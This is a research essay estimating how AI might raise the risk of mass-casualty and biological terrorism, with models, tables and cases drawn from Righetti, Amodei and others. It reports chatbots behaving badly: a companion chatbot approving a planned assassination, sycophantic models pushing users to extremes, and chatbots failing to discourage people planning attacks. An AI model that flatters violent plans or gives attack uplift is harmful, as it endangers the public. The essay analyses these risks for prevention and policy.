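Even without giving any help with weapons, AI can affect how many people hold beliefs that would let them kill without limit. Suppose 10,000 people hold such beliefs, one in 10,000 of them attempts an attack each year, and each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.001 a year, and it would double if the number of people with these beliefs doubled and the other two figures stayed the same.

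| What AI changes | Attempts per year | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.001 |
| 20 percent more people hold such beliefs | 1.2 | 0.0012 |
| Technical help makes success ten times as likely | 1 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.012 |

The numbers in the table are invented and are based on the assumption that technical help would not make more people want to carry out an attack. With these numbers, even a fairly large change in belief matters less than a large change in ability, though each increases the harm from the other.

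The clearest case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker predates the current generation of models. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which responded approvingly when he described his plan. But Chail was psychotic and had already been looking for ways to get near the royal family, so the chatbot probably did not give him the idea.

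In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had more than 3,000 ordinary users discuss political topics with chatbots. Users became more extreme and more certain when the chatbot flattered their views, and less so when it disagreed. They preferred the flattering chatbots and thought them less biased. This suggests that an angry person who can choose between models will pick one that makes them angrier.

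Models can also move people towards beliefs they did not hold. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,700 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase. Models can therefore also be used against radicalisation, if the person is willing to have that conversation.

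*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. A propagandist could train an open model the same way.

None of these experiments measured willingness to kill, and the participants were mostly ordinary people answering questions about everyday politics. Small average changes could still matter if they extended to the extremes. If willingness to kill followed a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations above the average would act, 32 people in a million would act. Moving everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise that to 48. But nobody has shown that chatbots affect the most extreme people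 as much as they affect the average person, and people with firm beliefs may be harder to move.

Chatbots seem to miss chances to talk people out of violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in 2026 that nine in ten leading chatbots failed to reliably discourage users planning violent attacks. ICCT cites other research arguing that chatbots' features reinforce radicalisation. ICCT's own collection of plots cannot be used to test this, because it covers how attackers used AI in their operations, not how they became radicalised.

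### Cheap propaganda

AI makes extremist propaganda cheaper to produce and easier to translate. It can also write propaganda that is about as persuasive as professionals' work. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues found that 24 percent of American respondents who read no propaganda agreed with its claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who read versions by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

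Islamic State supporters have used AI since about 2023 for images, chants, translations and news bulletins. A chatbot may have written some of the material about religious duty. Broekaert and Clarke ran a passage from the Afghan branch's 2025 article through a detection tool, which classified it as entirely AI-generated. They conclude that AI only moderately worsens the more likely threats, such as propaganda, though small gains can add up.

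The effect is probably even smaller for mass-casualty attacks. The Islamic State already recruited tens of thousands of foreigners with propaganda made by people, and its supporters mostly celebrate guns, knives and bombs in the material they produce. Al-Fahd wrote his treatise without AI, and it has been online for more than twenty years without leading to a successful attack.

### Grievances against AI

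AI can also give people new reasons for violence. ICCT mentions research on job losses and social isolation as sources of grievance, and on AI executives and data centres as targets. Someone harmed by an automated decision may have no obvious person to blame, and may direct their anger at whoever is most visible.

Two attacks in April 2026 fit this pattern. On April 6 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the federal complaint, he then went to the company's headquarters and said he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators reported that he was carrying the names and addresses of AI executives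 and investors and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

Both attackers targeted people they apparently held responsible, and neither is known to have shown interest in a CBRN weapon. Someone who attacks AI companies to prevent human extinction has a strong reason not to start a pandemic. Hundreds of millions of people worry about what AI will do to their work or their children, and so far only a handful have turned violent.

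The danger would be greater where people who hate AI also want to bring down industrial society. In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano traces violent opposition to technology through insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, some of whom place few limits on killing. Ted Kaczynski wanted the industrial system to collapse, and accepted in his manifesto that a sudden collapse would kill many people. His own bombs killed three. An imitator willing to use a chatbot could now get technical help that Kaczynski never had.

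## Lone attackers and cults with few restraints

Supporters, territory and doctrine restrain organisations more than they restrain individuals. Someone who answers to nobody may hold back only because the work is too hard, and the main argument for worrying about AI and mass-casualty weapons concerns people like this. It has four premises:

1. Few people can build a weapon that would cause mass casualties.
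2. Few people want to.
3. Hardly anyone both can and wants to.
4. AI gives the ability to people who already want to.

If all four are true, more people will become both able and willing, even if nobody's wishes change.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky wrote that few people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that "the overlap with people who would want to is even smaller". Karnofsky, who helped develop the ideas behind AI companies' safety policies and now works at Anthropic, argued that a model as good as a human adviser would make that expertise available to any determined user. He had in mind an attacker with a college education, no relevant training, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

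In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive". He thinks the two may now be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague has probably spent years earning a doctorate and has a promising career to lose. With AI, a disturbed loner who might otherwise carry out a school shooting would have a virologist's skill but not these reasons for restraint.

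### How many people are capable

The two American estimates that Olvera collected, from Matt Sharkey and Michael Montague, differ by a factor of roughly 100. Each expert started with a large population and removed the people who lacked something they would need.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | About 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000, including industry scientists and technicians |
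| Can do basic genetic work | 75% | No separate cut |
| Have the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Could work out how to produce a live virus | About a third | 10% |
| Could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough | No cut | 1% |
| People left | 6,000 to 10,000 | 40 to 70 |

Sharkey's cuts, applied one after another, actually give 5,000 to 7,500, but this hardly matters beside the gap between the two experts.

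Olvera reports that Montague and Sharkey disagreed about how hard it is to produce a live virus and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night. Almost all of the gap between their estimates comes from the second disagreement, over whether someone could run a secret project in a shared laboratory for several hundred days. Without his last cut, Montague would have 4,000 to 7,000 people left, close to Sharkey's figure, because his larger starting population roughly offsets the effect of his stricter views on equipment and know-how.

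AI could supply the know-how to produce a live virus, but not the privacy to do it unnoticed. If it taught everyone in these populations how, Montague's figure would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, and Sharkey's about threefold. Neither estimate covers people who might build a laboratory at home, where no colleagues would notice. Righetti puts the cost of the equipment at $10,000 to $100,000 and thinks a non-expert could probably set it up, though not easily. Karnofsky and Amodei worry most about these outsiders.

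Worldwide estimates are higher. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published sequence. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could make such a virus without anyone stopping them, with a plausible range of 23,000 to 405,000. He thinks the number would be about 981,000 if a future AI system could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. On his assumptions, only about 20,000 of the additional people would have doctorates in laboratory biology.

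The first premise is true on any of these estimates, since even 89,000 people is about one in 90,000 of the world's population. But Righetti's figures suggest that AI would greatly change what kind of person is capable. Most of the newcomers would not have trained for years among supervisors and colleagues, as most of today's experts have.

### Why skilled people so seldom attack

Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, is the best-known example of an expert turning to biological violence. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for about twenty years at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Investigators traced the spores to a flask he was responsible for and found that he had worked alone in the laboratory on an unusual number of late nights shortly before the mailings. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In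 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so some doubt about his guilt remains.

If the FBI was right, Ivins had the kind of unsupervised access that Montague considers rare, and nobody stopped him from using it. He also had a respected career and a great deal to lose. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his records and concluded that his history of mental illness should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Years of training and employment evidently do not filter out everyone who is unstable.

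But Ivins may not have wanted mass death, though Amodei presents him as one of the rare people with both ability and motive. Prosecutors believed that his vaccine programme was in trouble and that he hoped to save it by making people afraid of anthrax. That motive would show that he was willing to risk deaths, but not that he wanted as many as possible.

Cases like his may be so rare simply because few people want to commit terrorism, even if biologists are no less inclined to violence than anyone else. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy".

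If Amodei is right that experts are unusually stable and have more to lose, the newcomers would be more dangerous per person than today's experts. Righetti instead assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are about ten times as likely as other science graduates to try to make such a weapon, partly because they know it is possible and expect to succeed. By his reasoning, AI could make novices more willing to try as well as more able, because they too would expect to succeed.

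The number of engineers among jihadists is some evidence against a strong negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei replies that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed must be capable, whatever the correlation in the wider population. This may explain why the masterminds of major attacks are well educated. It is a less convincing explanation for the engineers among the militants Gambetta and Hertog studied, because many of those militants had never carried out a successful attack.

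The argument for concern does not depend on a negative correlation between capability and the wish to cause mass death, though. If that wish were equally common among experts and everyone else, a tenfold increase in the number of capable people would mean about ten times as many people with both the capability and the wish. A negative correlation would make the increase larger. The argument would fail only if the people AI made capable were much less willing than the experts, or if AI made very few people capable.

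### Attackers who answer to nobody

Ted Kaczynski had almost none of the restraints that come from belonging to an organisation. He had a doctorate in mathematics and lived alone in a cabin in Montana, with no followers to lose and no territory for a government to attack. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, and he worked on them for more than seven years before one killed anyone. Some of the experts Righetti consulted thought Kaczynski might have tried to make a virus if modern biology had been accessible to him.

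Kaczynski may still have had a moral limit. A bomb he put on an airliner in 1979 filled the cabin with smoke and forced an emergency landing. In a 1995 letter to The New York Times, he wrote that he had hoped to kill businesspeople but was now glad the bomb had failed, because some of the passengers would have been innocent. He was pressing newspapers to print his manifesto at the time, so he had a reason to sound scrupulous, but this also shows he cared what the public read and thought. Even an attacker with no constituency may want an audience, which some kinds of mass killing would alienate.

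Like a lone attacker, a cult that has cut itself off from the world may not care what outsiders think. But its members can share the work and keep one another motivated, as Aum Shinrikyo's did. Police can find a cult more easily than an unknown individual, however.

Apocalyptic belief does not always lead to violence against others. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, a Californian group that expected the Earth to be wiped clean, killed themselves but harmed nobody else. They had lived under strict discipline for years and supported themselves by designing websites, so they had both patience and technical skill. An outsider listing the group's restraints would have found very few and would have overestimated the danger to the public.

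### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four people and gutted the building. The clinic was closed at the time and no embryos were damaged, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025).

Bartkus was an efilist, someone who thinks exterminating all conscious life would be good because it would end suffering. He had no constituency to restrain him and no territory, he did not expect to survive, and his beliefs placed no limit on how many people should die. He also used AI. Records from a chat application show that in January 2025 he researched how to make powerful explosions, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided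 Material Support*.

He also had human help. Three days after that research, Daniel Park, who shared his views, arrived for a two-week visit, and the two men experimented in a garage. Prosecutors alleged that Park had shipped him about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient and later paid for another 90. OPB reports that the men had met in fringe online forums and that Park had been stockpiling the material for years. According to the Wikipedia article *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, Park died in custody in June 2025, so no jury heard the case against him.

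The bombing shows that someone who wants all life to end and has access to a chatbot can still choose a bomb. Bartkus said he wanted "to get people's attention", and *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes how much effort he put into getting it. He chose the clinic as a symbol of birth, recorded a 30-minute explanation, tried to livestream the attack, and wrote a website in the question-and-answer format that the Christchurch gunman had used in 2019. A disease would have suited this purpose badly, because it would have spread unseen for days and nobody would have connected it with his cause unless he claimed it.

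His choice does not show what he would have done with a working biological weapon. If he simply preferred a bomb, better advice on biology would not have changed his mind. If he assumed that a virus was beyond him, a better model could remove that restraint. The published evidence does not settle whether he ever considered a biological weapon. A bomb was unusually easy for him because he had been experimenting with explosives and knew someone with a large supply of the main ingredient. He also made his choice in early 2025, when chatbots were weaker than they are today.

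Nor does the case reveal how much AI contributed, since Bartkus might have learned the same things from Park or from a search engine.

### Patience and planning

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that violent people may not do what AI makes possible. A disease might infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies of many violent men. Most disturbed individuals might also lack the patience for a months-long project, even with AI's help.

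Research on lone attackers gives this objection some support. Righetti cites Ackerman and Pinson's finding that people acting alone usually attempt simpler plots. Many also reveal their plans. In two of the studies he collects, 21 and 26 percent of lone attackers disclosed details, and in a third, which used a broader definition, 76 percent leaked something. The grievance or paranoia behind an attack could also make someone bad at long technical work, which requires admitting mistakes and starting again.

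Kaczynski is an exception to most of this. A court-appointed psychiatrist diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, yet he worked alone and in secret for 17 years. Righetti also cites a 2017 study by Lindekilde and colleagues that found that the more autonomous lone attackers planned for longer and pursued more destructive weapons. The few people drawn to difficult weapons may therefore be more patient than the average lone attacker.

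To estimate how long people would keep trying, Righetti studied 13 CBRN plots and 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. He also surveyed experts and, as a check, looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. He settled on a rule that half of those still working give up each time the length of the project doubles.

| Time since starting | Share of people who reached one month and are still working |
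|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% |
| 6 months | 16% |
| 12 months | 8% |
| 24 months | 4% |

The evidence for these figures is thin and biased in both directions. People who give up early rarely appear in records, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. But police ended many of the recorded plots, some of which would have gone on longer.

If the figures are roughly right, AI could make impatience less of a restraint by shortening the work. Suppose a weapon takes a year to make. Of every 100 people who put in a month's work, eight would keep going long enough to finish. If AI cut the time to three months, 32 would finish.

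Righetti calculates from the survey that 63 percent of the expected successes by science graduates working without AI would come from people who spend at least a year on the work. He concludes that AI would have a large effect only if it could get novices through the work in three to six months, which would take a very capable system.

AI might also supply some of the planning and persistence. Amodei compares the help he fears to technical support lasting weeks or months, in which the model finds out what went wrong and suggests what to try next. An agent could break the project into steps, keep records and search for suppliers while its user slept.

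Current agents can do a lot of this at a computer. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50 percent reliability. By November METR was reporting up to 27 hours for public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. These were largely software tasks with answers that the agent could check. Laboratory work gives slower and more ambiguous feedback, and has to be done in person. An agent can remind its user to look after his cells, but he has to do the work himself, even after he loses interest. Active Site's eight-week trial is a poor guide to how long a novice would keep going with a current agent.

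In an interview summarised in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange argues that AI most helps people who have some real skill but are well short of expert. If he is right, AI currently does less for Amodei's disturbed loner than for someone like Kaczynski, who was clever, patient and technically trained. This weakens the fourth premise, since far fewer violent people are like Kaczynski. Amodei describes the near-term danger similarly. He thinks that, without safeguards, models are approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process.

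Imitation may also keep lone attackers away from biology. Amodei points out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology explains the change. Killers seem to copy other killers. Bartkus, for example, borrowed his format from one mass murderer and claimed another as a predecessor. Technical advice would not change which methods killers copy, but a single well-publicised biological attack might. Amodei regards all these obstacles as flimsy protection. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but with millions of people able to try over a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack.

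### How risk can rise while restraints hold

Suppose there are 1,000 violent groups and individuals. Fear of losing supporters, fear of retaliation or moral limits would stop 990 of them from using a mass-casualty weapon even if they had one. The other ten would use one but cannot make one. AI then becomes good enough to help five of those ten make one.

All 990 still refuse. A researcher who interviewed their leaders would correctly report that AI had not weakened their restraints or changed what they wanted. But the number of attackers who are both willing and able has risen from zero to five.

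AI could therefore make a mass-casualty attack more likely even if it does not change most terrorists' motives. The Real IRA's experience after Omagh is evidence about movements that need public support, but hardly any evidence about someone like Bartkus. The size of the unrestrained minority matters far more than the strength of the majority's restraints, and it is much harder to measure. According to Pozzoli, nobody had linked efilism to violent extremism before the Palm Springs bombing, so a survey of known violent movements would have missed Bartkus.

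## What the sorting implies for risk estimates

Any estimate of AI-enabled mass-casualty risk depends on an assumption about how many people would use a mass-casualty weapon if they could make one. Righetti states this assumption, which is easy to leave unstated, and gives his reasons for it in a model of epidemics caused by lone attackers. Readers can also use his inputs to calculate how much of the added risk comes from greater ability and how much from more people trying.

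### Righetti's model

The model covers individuals, and groups of up to five, who set out to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. Expected deaths per year are the product of six quantities:

number of people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths

Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a virus as complex as influenza if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of those people who would also complete the steps a laboratory trial leaves out, such as getting materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. The attempt rate counts only people who put in at least a month of serious work.

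Righetti gives a released virus about a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts for this figure, and he published little of the reasoning because it might help an attacker. He used the record of natural epidemics to estimate an average death toll of 2.5 million.

He then imagined an AI system that passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus within three months. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates as satisfactory. Active Site found nothing close to the first result in its trial of mid-2025 models, though its participants and tasks were different.

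| Input | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people per year, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people per year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

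These values come from Righetti's summary table, which mislabels the operational row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. His detailed text defines the figure as the share who succeed, and he gives biologists the higher value because they can offer more convincing reasons for what they order.

Righetti's estimate keeps the chance of operational success the same with AI, even though the imagined system is good at planning. The few graduates who could make a virus today are unusually talented and determined, so Righetti assumes that the newcomers' lower ability would roughly cancel out the system's help.

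He ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range, and reported the middle result. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, then made their own estimates. In the next table, brackets show 90 percent ranges, and all figures assume no added safeguards.

| | Now | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
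| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The two sets of estimates are close, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own numbers in it. The closeness also hides a lot of disagreement among the reviewers. For some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90 percent range lay above another's.

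### Separating ability from willingness

Righetti's AI scenario makes people more able and also doubles the attempt rate for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology. He reasoned that more people would try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. Multiplying out the values in his summary table separates the two effects.

For example, among graduates today, 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 gives 66,000 people who could do it. At 0.03 attempts per million people per year, they would release about 2 viruses per 1,000 years.

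| | Now | AI raises ability only | AI raises ability and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per 1,000 years by people with biology doctorates | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Releases per 1,000 years by graduates | 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Releases per 1,000 years by others | 0.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.17% | 0.81% | 1.38% |
| Share of releases by people with biology doctorates | 70% | 30% | 18% |

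Greater ability alone multiplies the risk by about 4.7, and the extra attempts multiply it by a further 1.7.

These results differ from Righetti's published medians of 0.15 and 1.05 percent because they come from multiplying single values, while he took the median of many simulations. His detailed tables also put operational success for people without doctorates at 26 percent instead of 33. Using 26 percent gives a risk of 0.16 percent now and 1.14 percent with AI, which is closer to his medians. Ability still accounts for most of the increase.

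The difference between medians and averages matters more for deaths. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the summary values imply an average of about 4,300 deaths a year now and 34,000 with AI, roughly twice his published figures. A few enormous epidemics raise the average without changing the median much, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about the average.

Under the decision rule, a better chance of success can lead to these extra attempts even if no one's desire for mass death has grown. The low attempt rate is therefore partly due to limited ability, a restraint that AI assistance can erode.

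On these numbers, vetting and supervising professional biologists addresses most of the risk from lone attackers today. In the AI scenario it would address less than a fifth of the risk, even though biologists would be twice as dangerous as they are now.

### How Righetti guessed the attempt rate

Nobody has a count of people who spend a month trying to start an epidemic, so Righetti compared such attempts with other rare kinds of violence and asked whether they were likely to be more or less common.

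| Comparison | Implied rate per person per year |
|---|---|
| People in START's database who pursued germs other than toxins, 1993–2024 (13 cases, about half assumed to be graduates) | 1 in 100 million graduates |
| Past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic if they could (about 2.5 since 1970) | 1 in 450 million graduates |
| Plots to kill an American president since the Second World War (32) | 1 in 400 million American adults |
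| Public mass shootings in the United States | Well below 1 in 66 million |
| Airline pilots who crash on purpose | Well below 1 in 3 million |
| Experts and forecasters surveyed about people without specialist training | 1 in 10 million |

The survey answers varied so widely that Righetti gave them less weight than the comparisons. Two respondents gave rates of about one in 1,000, which he thought absurd.

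He also started from people's beliefs, estimating how many Americans hold views that could justify causing an epidemic, how many of those people support violence, and how often people with other extreme views act on them. This gave a middle estimate of one attempt by an American adult every ten years, with a range from about one every seven months to one every 180 years.

For graduates, he finally used a rate of 0.03 per million, or one in 33 million. That is several times higher than any of the first three comparisons suggests, partly because he thinks public records miss most attempts. But an appendix to the same work puts the rate at about one in a billion, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The rate used in the model is thirty times that estimate and above the range.

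Part of the gap seems to come from an error. The appendix finds one presidential plot a year for every 400 million adults, but the main text gives 32 plots for the same number of adults, which makes such plots seem about thirty times as common as they were.

The choice greatly affects how much AI appears to raise the risk. If everyone without a biology doctorate attempted an attack at the appendix's rate, and AI doubled that rate, the risk would rise from 0.12 percent to 0.30 percent a year, a factor of about 2.4 instead of 8. The factor would be smaller because nearly all of the danger would still come from trained biologists, whom AI helps less.

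More research may not narrow the range by much. People find it very hard to tell a one-in-1,000-year event from a one-in-10,000-year event, and a few decades of history are too short to show the difference. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a rate from one decade may be wrong for the next. For instance, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s.

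Missing records may be the biggest problem. Righetti found about eight public cases involving ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually have such plans, which is over thirty times that rate. Governments hold private information that could reduce this uncertainty.

### Interest that difficulty conceals

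Even a complete list of past attempts would leave out people who liked the idea but never tried. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year's work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20 percent chance. Past attempts took place under the longer timeline and lower odds, or worse.

This could matter a lot, judging by his own numbers. His model applies the attempt rates only to people who could succeed. If the same rates applied to all 220 million people, about 2.6 people a year would already be starting work on an epidemic, or around 80 in thirty years. START's database has 13 individuals who pursued any germ in about that time, and probably few of them wanted an epidemic.

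The gap has at least three possible explanations. Most attempts may leave no public trace, or Righetti's rates may be too high. The rates may also describe what people would do if they could, in which case difficulty now holds back most of those who would otherwise try.

If the last explanation is right, doubling the attempt rate may be too small an increase. With AI, graduates would have an 11 percent chance of success in the laboratory, more than half the chance biologists have today. The graduates' attempt rate might therefore also rise much of the way to the biologists' rate, which is ten times as high. If the rate rose tenfold for everyone without a biology doctorate, the chance of an epidemic would be about 5.9 percent a year.

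The attempt rate may not rise that much. AI also improves bombs, which most attackers prefer, and few biologists have made viruses with bad intentions, even though they know biologists can make them. One of Righetti's reviewers considered raising the attempt rate in the AI scenario but decided it was too speculative.

Righetti also tested raising ability and willingness together. When graduates' laboratory success rose to 10 percent and nothing else changed, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When only their attempt rate rose, to one per million, the median stayed below 33,000. When both rose, it exceeded 100,000. A study of only one of these quantities could therefore miss most of a future increase in risk.

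### Other forecasts and their record

The largest survey of experts on this subject, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, found something similar. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

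These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's. The survey covers laboratory accidents, organised groups and states as well as lone attackers, which should make its estimates higher, but its death threshold is ten times as high, which should make them lower. Righetti also drew on the survey for several of his inputs, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of their answers. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk had already reached 1.5 percent.

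The institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, in connection with Active Site's trial, and that panel's median forecast for 2028 was still only 0.3 percent. This suggests that conditional forecasts poorly predict what experts will believe once the condition is met, although the panels were different, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The first panel may have expected a model that good at troubleshooting to be equally good at everything else an attacker needs.

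Experts had expected success on written tests to come later than it did, but the second panel overestimated success in the laboratory trial. The median forecaster surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected 27 percent of novices with AI to complete the three core tasks, and 5 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent.

Sixty-five panel members answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. If half the novices with AI succeeded in a later trial, the median estimate would rise to 1.3 percent.

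All these errors concerned ability, which researchers can test. Forecasts of overall risk depend just as much on the attempt rate, and nobody can check a forecast of that rate in the same way. Before the results came out, the middle half of the panel's estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

An older forecast suggests that experts can overestimate this risk. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent. Al-Qaeda in Iraq began setting off chlorine bombs the next year, which could count as CBRN attacks, but the chlorine killed hardly anyone. No terrorist has carried out an unequivocal mass-casualty CBRN attack since the survey.

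One such miss proves little, since an event forecast at 50 percent should fail to happen half the time. But if the experts meant a mass-casualty attack, and the risk had stayed at the level they estimated, the chance of no such attack between 2005 and late 2026 would have been about 5 percent. In the years after September 11, they may have assumed that groups that talked about these weapons would soon be able to use them.

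Relying on the quiet years since then would be just as risky. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that some teams invent detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurers, working separately, estimate how likely and costly each would be. That could uncover kinds of attack that nobody has considered, but the insurers would still have to guess how many people would attempt them.

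### Two opposite errors

One mistake is to treat every restraint as ability-based. An analyst who does this multiplies the historical rate of attacks by the uplift from AI and reports the result as the new risk.

Under Righetti's summary values, AI multiplies the number of capable people by about 9.4. Multiplying today's 0.17 percent by the same factor gives 1.6 percent, about twice the 0.81 percent that the model gives when attempt rates stay fixed. The simple multiplication gives too high a figure because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks non-biologists are much less likely to try.

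The error is worse for organisations. START's database records about eight CBRN attacks or attempted attacks a year since 1990, many of them by insurgents. Multiplying that rate by ten to forecast mass-casualty attacks would mean assuming that insurgents who used chlorine to frighten soldiers already wanted to kill large numbers of people.

Lasting motives for restraint also do not cap the total risk, as the earlier example of 1,000 violent groups and individuals showed. In Righetti's model, 99.99999 percent of people without biology doctorates make no attempt in a given year even with AI, yet the risk still rises several times over.

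Motives limit the risk, since there cannot be more attacks than attempts, but that limit is far above the present risk. If all 2.6 people a year in the earlier calculation released a virus, and one release in five took hold, the world would have an epidemic about every two years, roughly 300 times the model's estimate of today's risk. AI is very unlikely to make every attempt succeed, but motives alone would not prevent a very large increase in risk.

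| Method, using Righetti's summary values | Chance of an epidemic per year with AI |
|---|---|
| Assume that unchanged motives mean unchanged risk | 0.17% |
| Raise ability and keep attempt rates fixed | 0.81% |
| Raise ability and double attempt rates outside biology | 1.38% |
| Multiply today's risk by the growth in capable people | 1.6% |
| Raise ability and multiply attempt rates outside biology by ten | 5.9% |

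Even multiplying the historical rate by uplift can underestimate the risk, because that rate is too low if difficulty has been hiding a lot of interest.

### Why the model does not extend to organised groups

Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the people least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He regards his result as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk, because it leaves out larger groups, states and weapons such as anthrax.

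His model assumes that greater ability either raises the attempt rate or leaves it unchanged. For a group with supporters to lose, greater ability could lower the rate, as it would for the movement in the worked example of the decision rule. Filling the gap by adding a row to his table for terrorist organisations, with a higher chance of success and an attempt rate from the historical record, would miss this possibility.

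A model of terrorist organisations would need to sort them first, however roughly, because an average attempt rate for all of them would not describe any one group. The model could give cults and other groups that expect no backlash a rate that rises with ability, much as Righetti assumes for graduates. For groups that depend on a constituency, the rate would need to stay near zero as ability rises, with some allowance for leaders who misjudge the backlash or expect to escape blame.

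Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, include armed groups. They multiply attempt rate, success rate and severity, and judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both attempts and successes. They are less sure about severity, because AI does not remove the physical obstacles to carrying out an attack. They say these judgements concern only the direction of each change. Their conclusion would therefore hold whether the increase in attempts came entirely from a few cults or from all groups, but the two cases would call for very different responses.

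### What company thresholds measure

AI companies' safety policies call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, the thresholds concern what a model can help someone do. Gupta and colleagues found that the policies call for largely the same evidence: that a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction and materially improves their ability to produce and deploy a weapon reliably.

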